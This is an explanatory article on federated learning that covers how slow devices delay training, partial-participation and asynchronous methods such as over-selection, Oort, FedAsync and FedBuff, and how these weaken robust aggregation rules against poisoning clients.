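# Asynchronous and Partial-Participation Federated Learning: Tolerating Slow Devices and What It Costs in Security

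## How federated learning works and why slow devices hold it up

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. A server sends the current model to clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the resulting change, called a local update, and the server merges these updates into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. They worked at Google and were thinking of phones, where the words people type and the photos they take are useful training data but often private. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list deployments including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's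 Siri, and credit rating for small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank.

In the standard synchronous algorithm, the server waits for a group of clients to finish before it changes the model, so each round takes as long as its slowest client. Two common methods shorten the wait. Under partial participation, only some clients contribute to a given change, and under asynchronous training, the server changes the model as client updates arrive. However, both methods disrupt the conditions the server relies on to limit the damage from a dishonest client.

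### The training objective and one round

Suppose there are $K$ clients, client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total. Write $F_k(w)$ for the average error, or loss, that a model with parameters $w$ makes on client $k$'s examples. McMahan and colleagues set the goal as finding the $w$ that minimises

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w).$$

The weights $n_k/n$ make $f(w)$ equal to the average loss over all the clients' examples, so a client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100. No participant can compute $f$ directly, because none sees all the data. Any single $F_k$ may be a poor guide to $f$, since one person's phone reflects that person's habits. Researchers call such differences between clients data heterogeneity, or "non-IID" data.

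Federated averaging approaches the goal in repeated rounds, each with four steps:

1. The server picks a random set of clients $S_t$, the cohort, and sends each of them the current model $w^t$.
2. Each client in the cohort trains the model by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of its examples, works out the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest (the negative gradient), moves the parameters a little that way, and repeats this for one or more passes over its data. It ends with its own model $w_k^{t+1}$.
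3. Each client sends the result back.
4. The server averages the results, weighting each client by its number of examples.

Pfeiffer, Rapp and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Computationally-Constrained Heterogeneous Devices*, write the last step with weights that sum to one over the cohort:

$$w^{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_k^{t+1}.$$

If a client with 100 examples returns 2.0 for some parameter and a client with 300 examples returns 4.0, the new value is $0.25 \times 2.0 + 0.75 \times 4.0 = 3.5$. Because every client in the cohort started from $w^t$, the server gets the same result by taking the same weighted average of the local updates $\Delta_k = w_k^{t+1} - w^t$ and adding it to $w^t$. Most work on security uses this form with local updates.

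Devices do so much of the work themselves because communication is slow. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less, and found that longer local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending one gradient per round.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks does not always give a usable network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each network on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging therefore works partly because the networks start from the same parameters.

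### Stragglers

The server cannot begin step 4 until the clients return their updates. A client that takes much longer than the others is a straggler. Some stragglers have slow processors or poor connections, and others have more work to do. A client that makes $E$ passes over $n_k$ examples in batches of size $B$ performs $E n_k / B$ training steps, so ten times the data means ten times the work on the same hardware. Some clients never return an update because the owner starts using the phone or unplugs it. *Federated Learning* (2025) describes the same wait in networks without a central server, where devices exchange updates only with their neighbours and a new iteration starts once all the devices have finished.

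Waiting gets worse as the cohort grows, because a round lasts as long as its slowest member. If each device independently has probability $p$ of being slow, a cohort of $m$ devices contains at least one slow device with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^m.$$

Suppose a device normally needs one minute but has a 1% chance of needing ten. A cohort of 10 waits ten minutes in about 10% of rounds, a cohort of 100 in about 63%, and a cohort of 1,000 in nearly all of them. A device needs 1.09 minutes on average, but the average round takes about 6.7 minutes with 100 devices and about ten with 1,000. For most of that time, nearly every device has finished and is idle.

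Production measurements look worse than the worked example. *PAPAYA* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021; published at MLSys 2022) reports on Meta's system while it trained a language model on phones. Training times across millions of clients spanned more than two orders of magnitude, and rounds of 1,000 clients lasted on average 21 times the mean client training time. That ratio can't exceed about nine in the worked example, where no device takes longer than ten minutes, but the real distribution has a much longer tail. The same arithmetic applies to any server that waits for every client, though the multiple may well differ on other systems, since this figure comes from one application at one company whose engineers were presenting an asynchronous alternative.

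Smaller cohorts would shorten the wait, but each step would draw on fewer clients' data. Enlarging a cohort brings diminishing returns. When Huba and colleagues doubled the number of phones training at once from 1,300 to 2,600, total training time fell by only 17% while communication rose by 73%.

The server can also set a deadline. In Google's production system, described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), each round has a target number of devices and a time limit. If enough devices report in time, the server updates the model. If too few do, it abandons the round, and the work of the devices that did report is wasted. Meta's synchronous system invited extra clients and discarded the updates that arrived last, a method called over-selection. It processed a million client updates in 18.6 hours this way, compared with 130.6 hours when the server waited for every client.

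Slow devices often hold different kinds of data from fast ones, so discarding their updates can lose useful information as well as waste computation. Huba and colleagues found that the slowest clients tended to have the most training examples. More generally, *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) notes that a straggler's update may still matter to the shared model, depending on how data are distributed. This is the practical reason for asynchronous training, which keeps late updates.

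### What a malicious client controls

A server in federated learning can't inspect a client's data or watch it train, so it has to take the client's update, a list of numbers, more or less on trust. Researchers usually model the worst case as a client that may send any update, which they call a Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that such clients know the whole system and the learning algorithm and can collude. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, also let them see the updates that honest clients send. Few real attackers would know that much, but the assumption is useful because a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones. The attacker doesn't control the server or the honest clients' devices.

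A malicious client also chooses when, or whether, to reply. In a synchronous round, where the server waits for every client, this lets it do little more than cause delay. The choice matters much more when the server treats early and late replies differently.

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through such a client. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by swapping labels, and then trains normally. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the training process or the update itself. Zhang and colleagues also classify attacks by aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general or stops training from converging. A targeted attack adds a behaviour the attacker has chosen and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. They give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a particular sticker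 is on it. Targeted attacks are harder to notice because the model still does well on ordinary test data.

A free-rider is a different kind of dishonest client, one that obtains the model or a reward without contributing any real training. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes free-riders in its survey of threats.

### Mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum

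Plain averaging gives no protection against poisoning. If three honest clients send updates that would raise a parameter by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a malicious fourth client sends 100, the mean is 25.75, far from any honest update. Blanchard and colleagues prove that whatever fixed, non-zero weights the server uses, one malicious client that knows the other updates can make the weighted average equal any value it chooses. Weighting clients by their number of examples, as federated averaging does, therefore doesn't help.

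Robust aggregation rules replace the mean with a statistic that a minority of extreme values can't shift far. Yin and colleagues analyse two of them. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value the clients sent for each parameter, or the midpoint of the middle two. Here that gives 1.05, even if the malicious client sends a million. The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* removes a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end for each parameter and averages the rest. With $\beta = 1/4$, the server drops 0.9 and 100 and again gets 1.05. The two rules agree here because, with only four values, both average the middle two. In a large cohort, the trimmed mean averages many more updates than the median does, but the server has to choose $\beta$ at least as large as the malicious share.

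*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, picks one client's entire update and uses that. Let $m$ be the number of updates and $f$ the number of malicious ones the server wants to tolerate. For each update, Krum finds the $m - f - 2$ other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances to them. The update with the lowest total wins, and ties go to the client with the lowest identifier. The guarantee requires $m > 2f + 2$, so one malicious client calls for at least five updates, and the four-value example falls just short. With a fifth, honest value of 1.05, each score covers the two nearest neighbours:

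| Update | Two nearest neighbours | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.05 | 0.0325 |
| 1.0 | 1.05 and 0.9 (or 1.1) | 0.0125 |
| 1.05 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.005 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 and 1.0 | 0.0125 |
| 100 | 1.1 and 1.05 | about 19,572 |

Krum selects 1.05. It scores each update only by the distances to its nearest neighbours, which protects it from colluding clients. If the score included the distances to all other updates, several colluding clients could send extreme values to shift the centre of the whole set, and one more could place its update at that centre and be selected.

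Each of these rules fails when there are too many malicious values. Keep the original three honest values and add more and more clients that all send 100:

| Malicious clients | Malicious share | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean (one value dropped at each end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 25.75 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 40.60 | 1.10 | 34.03 |
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 50.50 | 50.55 | 50.53 |
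| 4 of 7 | 57% | 57.57 | 100 | 60.42 |

The median resists the attack as long as honest values outnumber malicious ones. With four malicious values and three honest ones, the middle value is malicious, so the attacker sets the parameter. The trimmed mean fails with fewer malicious values in this table because the server trims only one value at each end. Krum can also fail when malicious clients are a minority. With two malicious clients among five and $f$ set to 2, each score counts only the nearest neighbour. The two malicious values of 100 are at distance zero from each other, so Krum selects one of them.

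An honest majority limits the harm malicious clients can do but doesn't eliminate it. Blanchard and colleagues note that the median of a set with more honest than malicious values always lies between two honest values, but honest values can differ in sign. In a five-client example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), the honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which an honest client sent, but its sign is opposite to that of the honest mean, so the server moves the parameter the wrong way.

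Yin and colleagues put a floor under this residual harm. Suppose each of $m$ clients holds $s$ examples drawn from the same distribution, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious. For a class of well-behaved (strongly convex) problems, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ms}},$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors. The trimmed mean reaches this floor, and so does the median when each client has enough data. The second term is ordinary statistical noise and shrinks as more clients join. The first is the attacker's contribution, and it depends on the malicious share and on how much data each client has. Recruiting more clients in the same proportions leaves it where it was.

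Real clients' data rarely comes from a single distribution, and experiments under these conditions are much less encouraging than the theory. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, tested eight robust rules against five attacks. Several rules kept accuracy high in some settings, but none did so in all of them. Every rule got markedly worse on heterogeneous data, and some failed even with no malicious client present. An honest client with unusual data sends an unusual update, and a rule that discounts outliers discounts that update too. When honest updates vary widely, malicious ones are also harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues, who built a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, note that Krum and the median deal well with crude attacks such as random noise, whereas later attacks keep their updates within the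 normal spread of honest ones.

### Three conditions behind the robust rules

Median, trimmed mean and Krum all work by comparing updates with one another. This comparison is only meaningful if the server has many updates at once, all computed from the same model and most of them from honest clients. Methods for tolerating slow devices can violate each of these conditions.

A server can tell that an update of 100 looks wrong by comparing it with other updates, such as 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Without them, it needs outside information, such as clean data of its own. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) proves that a rule that processes each update separately and then averages the results can't be robust without such information. A fully asynchronous server applies each update on arrival, so it has only one update to examine at a time.

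The common starting model matters because Krum's guarantee assumes that honest updates are independent draws from a single distribution, centred on the true gradient at the current model. *SecureAFL* (2026) also attributes the possibility of statistical comparison in synchronous training to having a batch of updates from one model. In asynchronous training, a slow client may return an update based on a model that the server has since replaced several times. This staleness can make an honest update look as strange as a malicious one. The server could restore the common starting point by telling all clients to restart from the newest model, which *Soft Throttling* describes as a hard restart, but the stragglers would lose their unfinished work.

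The honest majority must exist among the updates that the server combines in one step, not just in the whole population of clients. Li and colleagues had all clients take part in every round of their experiments because a random subset can by chance contain more malicious clients than honest ones. Partial participation routinely uses only a subset of clients, and when the server keeps only the earliest replies, response speed determines which clients are included.

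## Partial participation and who gets left out

Federated averaging already uses partial participation, because only a random cohort of clients trains in each round. Many systems favour clients that are fast or have useful data, which changes what the model learns.

Let $A_t$ be the set of clients whose updates the server uses in round $t$. Under full participation, $A_t$ contains all $K$ clients. Under partial participation it contains fewer, and client $k$ belongs to it with some probability $q_k$. Over many rounds, training then minimises roughly

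$$\tilde f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{q_k n_k}{\sum_{j} q_j n_j}\, F_k(w)$$

instead of the original objective $f(w)$. If every client has the same $q_k$, the probabilities cancel and the two objectives agree. A client with half the usual probability has half the usual weight. A client with $q_k = 0$ has none, and longer training doesn't help it.

### The main forms

| Form | What the server does | What decides whose work counts |
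|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Picks a cohort at random and waits for it | Chance |
| Over-selection or a deadline | Ignores updates that arrive late | The clock |
| Guided selection | Picks clients with useful data and fast devices | The server |
| Unfinished local work | Accepts as much training as each device managed | The device |

When a server randomly samples $m$ of $K$ clients, each client has the same probability, $m/K$, of being included (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022, *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning*). Sampling makes individual rounds noisier but doesn't change the objective. Random sampling alone does little about stragglers.

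Accepting unfinished work is an attempt to keep slow devices in the cohort without waiting for them. The best-known method is FedProx, which Tian Li, Anit Kumar Sahu and colleagues published in 2020. It lets a slow device make fewer passes over its data than a fast one. Each device also minimises a slightly different loss,

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w^t \rVert^2,$$

where $w^t$ is the model the server sent and $\mu$ sets the strength of the added "proximal" term. This term penalises a device for moving far from $w^t$, so devices that train for longer don't drift too far from the rest. Hard, Girgis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning*, point out that FedProx doesn't account for communication delays. A phone with a poor connection can do less training and still reply late.

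The server can also give slow devices a smaller model. *FLuID* (2023) does this by leaving out the neurons whose values are changing least. Accuracy still fell as the share of slow devices rose from 10% to 40%, because more devices were then training only part of the model.

### Over-selection at Google

Google's production system combined random sampling with over-selection. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out of a typical round because of computation errors, network failures or changes in eligibility, such as an owner unplugging the phone. The server therefore usually selected 130% of the phones it needed, which covered the drop-outs and allowed it to discard some stragglers.

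Suppose the server needs 300 updates and 8% of phones drop out. The times below are invented, but rounds for Google's keyboard model took about two to three minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The server picks 390 phones at random from those that have checked in and sends them the model. |
| 0:00 to 2:10 | The phones train and send back updates. About 31 drop out. |
| 2:10 | The 300th update arrives. The server changes the model and ends the round. |
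| After 2:10 | About 59 phones are still training or uploading. The server ignores their updates. |

The server ignores about one in six of the phones that would have finished. If phones finished in random order, each would lose about a sixth of its chances to contribute, and the training objective wouldn't change. But if the same 10% of phones are always the slowest, a typical round has about 36 of them among its 359 potential finishers, and all 36 are among the 59 that the server ignores. These phones almost never influence the model, although the server keeps inviting them and they keep using energy to train. If the slow group is 30% of phones, some of its updates get through, but they make up only about 16% of those the server uses.

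Google's engineers acknowledged that federated averaging assumes all devices are equally likely to take part and finish, whereas their phones trained only while charging and on an unmetered connection, which most people in some countries rarely have. They also excluded phones with less than 2 GB of memory. To guard against bias, they tested each finished model on live users before release, and they had not seen bias cause trouble in practice. Such tests would catch a model that is worse overall, but could easily miss one that is worse for a small group unless someone measures that group separately.

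### Oort's selection score

With guided selection, the server tries to avoid stragglers before the round begins. In FedCS, a simple version, clients estimate how long they will need, and the server excludes those above a threshold. Its developers found that this could halve the time needed to reach a target accuracy, according to Németh and colleagues.

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Oort*, weigh speed against the value of a client's data. Let client $i$ hold $n_i$ examples with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_{n_i}$, let $t_i$ be the time it takes, and let $T$ be the round length the server would like. The client's score is

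$$n_i\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \ell_j^2}\;\times\;\begin{cases}(T/t_i)^{\alpha} & \text{if } t_i > T,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first factor estimates statistical usefulness. It multiplies the number of examples by their typical (root-mean-square) loss, so it is high for a client with many examples that the current model handles badly. The size of each example's gradient would in theory be a better guide, but measuring it would take an extra pass over the data. Loss is a practical substitute because clients already compute it during training, and a large loss often goes with a large gradient.

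The second factor is the speed penalty. In the experiments $\alpha$ was 2, so a client that took twice the preferred time kept a quarter of its score. Fast clients get no bonus, because finishing early doesn't shorten a round that is waiting for others. Three invented clients show how the factors combine:

| Client | Examples | Typical loss | Time | Score if $T$ = 60 s | Score if $T$ = 90 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
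| A | 100 | 2 | 50 s | 200 | 200 |
| B | 300 | 2 | 120 s | 150 | 337.5 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 20 s | 100 | 100 |

Client B has the most useful data, but Oort ranks it below A when the preferred round length $T$ is short. Oort raises $T$ whenever the total usefulness of the selected clients over the last 20 rounds falls below that of the 20 before, which makes slower clients like B more likely to be selected. When Lai and colleagues switched this adjustment off, final accuracy was 2.4% to 3.1% lower, because training kept using fast clients whose data could no longer improve the model much.

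The server has no loss values for a client until that client has trained at least once. Oort therefore reserves part of each cohort for clients it has never tried. In the experiments, this share started at 90% and shrank by 2% of its value each round, reaching about 20% after 75 rounds. When device speed can be estimated, for instance from the phone model, Oort tries faster devices first. A slow client may therefore wait a long time to be selected, even if its data are useful.

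The server fills the remaining places with clients that already have scores. It finds the lowest score that would get a place if it simply took the highest scorers, puts every client above 95% of that cutoff in a pool, and draws from the pool with probability proportional to score. Clients also get a small bonus that grows with the time since they last took part, because an old loss may no longer reflect how well the model fits their data.

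A high loss can also come from mislabelled data, or from a client that reports a false loss to get selected. To limit the effect of such outliers, Oort caps scores, for example at the 95th percentile, and stops choosing a client by score after a set number of selections (ten in the experiments). Neither safeguard can distinguish a corrupted client from an honest one whose data are unusual and valuable.

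Lai and colleagues tested Oort on real datasets with simulated devices. It reached a target accuracy between 1.2 and 14.1 times as fast as random selection, with both methods using 30% over-selection. But participation was much less even. In one image-recognition test, Oort reached the target in 5.8 hours, compared with 36.3 for random selection, but the variance in the number of rounds per client was 6.52, up from 0.39 with random selection. Developers can add a term to Oort's score that favours clients that have participated little. With half the weight on this term, training took 13.1 hours and the variance fell to 2.03. Final accuracy also fell, from 64.2% to 59.7%, but was still above the 57.3% of random selection. These accuracies are overall figures, so they don't show how well the model worked for the clients that Oort seldom chose.

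### When is it harmless to discard slow devices?

The argument for discarding late updates is that the fast clients are a good enough sample. If their data resemble everyone else's, a model trained on them should also work for the rest.

In *Straggler-Resilient Federated Learning*, Reisizadeh, Tziotis and colleagues (2020) propose FLANP, a method that starts with the fastest clients and trains until further training on their data would bring no real benefit. It then doubles the number of clients, again choosing the fastest, and repeats this until all have joined. They assume that each client holds $s$ examples drawn from a common distribution, and that the average loss on $n$ clients' data differs from the true expected loss by at most $c/(ns)$, for a constant $c$. Under these assumptions, for strongly convex problems, a model that is good enough for $m$ clients is within $3c/(ms)$ of the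 best possible loss for $2m$ clients. Each stage therefore starts close to its goal, and the slowest devices train only near the end.

FLANP eventually includes every client because more examples reduce the error. Permanently leaving out the slowest sixth of clients would raise the error bound $c/(ns)$ by 20%. That increase may be acceptable in exchange for much shorter rounds, but only if a client's speed is unrelated to what its data contain.

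This condition can fail if clients are slow because they have a lot of data to train on, or if people with slow devices differ from other users. Hard and colleagues note that a phone's memory and connection speed may correlate with its owner's income, and that a speech model trained without slow phones might make more errors on some dialects.

Huba and colleagues at Meta measured the first effect in production by training a next-word prediction model with and without over-selection. They grouped clients by how much training data each held and evaluated the model by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, so lower is better.

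| Clients | Without over-selection | With over-selection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.38 | 72.97 | 7% |
| 75th percentile of data volume | 66.64 | 73.10 | 10% |
| 99th percentile of data volume | 47.82 | 73.24 | 53% |

Without over-selection, the model worked best for the clients with the most data. Over-selection removed this advantage entirely. The average rose by only 7%, so the average alone doesn't show most of the damage. The 99th percentile refers to data volume, not slowness, although the two were closely correlated in this system. Both models had received a million client updates. A developer could use the time over-selection saves for more training, but the extra updates would come from the same skewed selection of clients.

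### Experiments on slow clients with unique data

Hard and colleagues tested the more serious case, in which slow clients hold data that nobody else has. One task used handwritten characters from 3,400 simulated clients, one per writer. They chose 800 clients as stragglers and removed the digits 0 to 4 from all the others, so the model could learn these digits only from the stragglers. In a second task, only stragglers had images of vehicles. In a third, which used Stack Overflow posts, only stragglers had posts tagged "math" or "C++".

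They ran each task under two models of delay. In the first, all device speeds come from the same distributions, and a client's training time depends on how many examples it has. In the second, straggler clients also have slower devices and connections. Under this second model, the median straggler in the handwriting task took 152 seconds and the median standard client took 59. "Straggler accuracy" means accuracy on test examples of the kinds that only stragglers hold.

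When devices were equally fast, over-selection did no harm on the handwriting task. With federated averaging, straggler accuracy rose slightly, from 71.1% to 72.3%. The results were very different when the stragglers were slow. The table gives medians over ten runs, each with 100,000 client updates. FedAdam is federated averaging with an adaptive step size on the server, and the last two methods are the researchers' own.

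| Method | Straggler accuracy | Total accuracy | Simulated days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, waiting for everyone | 70.8% | 83.2% | 9.0 |
| Federated averaging with over-selection | 53.2% | 79.0% | 3.1 |
| Federated averaging with a training time limit | 57.8% | 77.9% | 2.0 |
| FedAdam, waiting for everyone | 79.8% | 85.4% | 8.9 |
| FedAdam with over-selection | 55.8% | 80.2% | 3.1 |
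| FARe-DUST | 91.7% | 87.0% | 3.1 |
| FeAST-on-MSG | 99.2% | 65.2% | 2.1 |

Over-selection, in which the server invited 60 clients and used the first 50, made training almost three times as fast but lowered straggler accuracy by 18 points with federated averaging and 24 with FedAdam. Hard and colleagues attribute the loss to the server dropping every client with straggler data, but some must have got through, because a model that had never seen the digits 0 to 4 wouldn't get half of them correct. About 14 of the 60 clients would be stragglers, so even if all ten discarded clients were stragglers, about four would still be used.

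The time-limit method tests the effect of accepting unfinished work. Every client trained until the time limit, so fast clients made more than one pass over their data and stragglers completed only part of one. On the image task, straggler accuracy fell from 47.9% to 18.3%, far below the 40.5% with over-selection. Including a slow client doesn't help much if its update reflects very little training. This wasn't a full test of FedProx, because the tested method had no proximal term, and the researchers tried only one time limit.

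Excluding slow clients reduces accuracy less when other clients hold similar data. On the Stack Overflow task, over-selection lowered FedAdam's straggler accuracy only from 25.6% to 24.8% and cut simulated training time from 70 days to under five. Posts about mathematics and C++ share most of their vocabulary with other posts, so the model could learn much about them from the fast clients' data.

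### Using late updates without waiting

The server could keep each client's last update and reuse it in rounds the client misses, so that absent clients stay represented. This suits a small group of hospitals much better than a large population of phones, because the server has to store an update for every client, and each client has to return often enough for its stored update to stay relevant. Google trained a keyboard model with 1.4 million parameters on data from 1.5 million users over 3,000 rounds. At four bytes per parameter, storing one update per user would take about 8.4 terabytes. With a few hundred phones in each round, a typical user would have taken part only about once, so most stored updates would never be refreshed.

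FARe-DUST stores sums for whole rounds instead. The server updates the model as soon as the fastest clients have replied, and it keeps the summed update of each recent round (the last 50 in the handwriting task). When a straggler replies, the server adds the late update to the sum for the round in which the straggler started. To create a "teacher" model, the server picks a stored sum at random and applies it to the current model. Each client in the next cohort receives both models and trains the current one on its own data while also moving that model's outputs closer to the teacher's, a technique known as distillation. Fast clients can therefore pass on some of what the stragglers' data contained, but every client has to download two models instead of one.

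In FeAST-on-MSG, the server trains its main model on the fast replies and also maintains a second model. Once a round's late updates arrive, the server computes what that round would have produced with them included and averages the result into the second model, which it releases at the end. Late updates therefore delay only the final model.

FARe-DUST had the more convincing results of the two methods. On handwriting, it beat plain federated averaging on both accuracy measures in about a third of the time. On the image task, it roughly matched the straggler accuracy of FedAdam without over-selection (51.9% versus 52.2%) in less than half the time. FeAST-on-MSG learned the stragglers' digits almost perfectly but did badly on everything else. The researchers tuned it for straggler accuracy alone and say they overdid it. They tuned both new methods for each task but mostly took the settings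 for federated averaging and FedAdam from earlier work, so the comparison is probably somewhat biased toward the new methods.

### A slow clinic with a rare disease

Suppose 20 clinics train a diagnostic model together and each has 500 records. One clinic has an old computer and always finishes last. It also holds all 50 of the group's records of a rare disease.

If the server invites 13 clinics and uses the first ten replies, it uses the slow clinic's reply only when at least three of the other 12 drop out. With the 8% drop-out rate from the phone example, that happens in about 7% of the rounds the slow clinic is invited to. The model may still do well on average, because the rare disease accounts for only 0.5% of all records.

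Oort might do better at first. The model handles the rare cases badly, so the clinic reports a high loss and earns a high usefulness score. But if the clinic takes three times the preferred round length, the speed penalty divides its score by nine. The cap on scores limits how far an unusually high loss can offset this penalty, and after ten selections the clinic leaves the scored pool. If the server has never tried the clinic, exploration will reach it late because it is slow.

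FARe-DUST would at least use the clinic's late updates. But the stragglers in the handwriting experiment made up almost a quarter of all clients, so their updates could reinforce one another. The experiment doesn't show whether distillation would preserve what a single clinic contributes.

Németh and colleagues describe inclusion policies, under which the server guarantees a place to clients with scarce but valuable data even when they fail the usual tests. But the server can't see the data, so it can't identify these clients by itself. Among 20 clinics that know one another, someone can tell the operator which ones have rare records, and waiting for every clinic in every round may be practical. Neither option is realistic with millions of anonymous phones.

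The clinics could also wait for the slow one only every fifth round and give its update five times the normal weight. Its average influence would then be about the same as under full participation, and the other four rounds would be fast. But any error or deliberate manipulation in that clinic's update would also count five times as much.

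## Asynchronous updates, staleness and buffers

Asynchronous training has no rounds. The server sends the newest model to each client as it becomes free, while the others keep training. A slow client therefore doesn't delay the others, but the model it trained on may be out of date by the time its update arrives.

### Measuring staleness

The staleness of an update is the number of new model versions the server makes between the client's download and the use of its update. Suppose clients A, B and C need two, five and nine minutes, respectively, to download, train and upload. All three start with version 0. The server makes a new version whenever an update arrives, and the client that sent the update immediately starts again with the newest version.

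| Minute | Client | Version it trained on | Server's version on arrival | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | C | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The asynchronous server makes six new models in these nine minutes, while a synchronous server waiting for all three clients would have made one. An update's staleness depends on the other clients' activity as well as the client's own speed. If C trained alone, its updates would take just as long but have no staleness.

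Staleness matters because the best update changes as the model moves. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $w$ and loss $w^2/2$, so the gradient is $w$ and the best value is 0. A client downloads the model at $w = 4$ and computes a gradient of 4. Meanwhile, other clients' updates move the model to $w = 1$. With a step size of 0.5, the stale gradient then moves the model to −1, which is as far from the best value as before, whereas a fresh gradient would have moved it to 0.5.

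### FedAsync: one update at a time

The simplest remedy is to give stale updates less weight. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Asynchronous Federated Optimization*, proposed a method called FedAsync, in which the server mixes each arriving client model into its own:

$$w^{t+1} = (1 - a_t)\,w^t + a_t\,w_{\text{client}}, \qquad a_t = a \cdot s(\tau).$$

Here $a$ is a number between 0 and 1, $\tau$ is the staleness, and $s$ is a function that equals 1 for a fresh update. Xie and colleagues tested three choices of $s$:

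- Constant: $s(\tau) = 1$, which ignores staleness.
- Polynomial: $s(\tau) = (1+\tau)^{-c}$, which falls smoothly.
- Hinge: $s(\tau) = 1$ up to a threshold $b$, and $1/(r(\tau - b) + 1)$ beyond it.

With exponent $c = 0.5$ and staleness 3, the polynomial gives $4^{-0.5} = 0.5$, so the update gets half its normal weight. The next table uses that exponent and one of the hinge settings from the experiments ($b = 4$, $r = 10$).

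| Staleness | Constant | Polynomial | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With these settings, the hinge works almost like a deadline. An update one version past the threshold loses 91% of its weight.

FedAsync mixes whole models, and this has a side effect. Suppose a parameter stood at 1.0 when a client downloaded it, the client trained it up to 1.5, and the server's value has since reached 2.0. With $a = 0.6$ and staleness 3, the polynomial weight is 0.3 and the new value is $0.7 \times 2.0 + 0.3 \times 1.5 = 1.85$. The client's training raised the parameter, yet its contribution lowers the server's value. Writing $\Delta$ for the client's update makes the reason visible:

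$$w^{t+1} = w^t + a_t\Delta - a_t\,(w^t - w^{t-\tau}).$$

The last term undoes a fraction $a_t$ of the change in the server's model since the client downloaded it. A server that only added the weighted update would get $2.0 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 2.15$.

FedAsync also adds a proximal term to each client's loss, as FedProx does. Xie and colleagues prove that the method converges for a restricted class of non-convex problems if staleness never exceeds a fixed limit.

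The FedAsync experiments covered image recognition and language modelling with 100 simulated devices, with each update's staleness drawn at random up to a maximum of 4 or 16. FedAsync learned faster per gradient than federated averaging when staleness was low, and about as fast in the worst case. Large values of $a$ made training unstable, especially with the constant weighting, and both staleness-dependent weightings helped. Because staleness was random and not tied to particular devices, these tests couldn't show what happens when the same clients are always late. They also measured progress per gradient, so they didn't show how much time asynchrony saves.

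### FedBuff: updates in batches

A server with a thousand clients training at once would have to make a new model for every single arrival under FedAsync. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, collect updates in a buffer first. In their method, FedBuff, $K$ is the size of this buffer (no longer the number of clients), and the number of clients training at any moment is the concurrency. The algorithm runs as follows:

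1. The server starts with a model $w^0$, an empty running sum and a counter at zero.
2. Whenever fewer clients are training than the concurrency allows, the server picks an available one and sends it the current model $w^t$.
3. The client takes $Q$ steps of stochastic gradient descent with step size $\eta_\ell$. It returns the starting model minus the final one, $\Delta_i$.
4. The server adds $\Delta_i$ to the running sum and raises the counter by one. The model doesn't change yet.
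5. When the counter reaches $K$, the server divides the sum by $K$ to get $\bar\Delta$ and sets $w^{t+1} = w^t - \eta_g \bar\Delta$, where $\eta_g$ is the server's step size.
6. The server resets the sum and the counter. Clients that are still training carry on, and their updates go into a later buffer.

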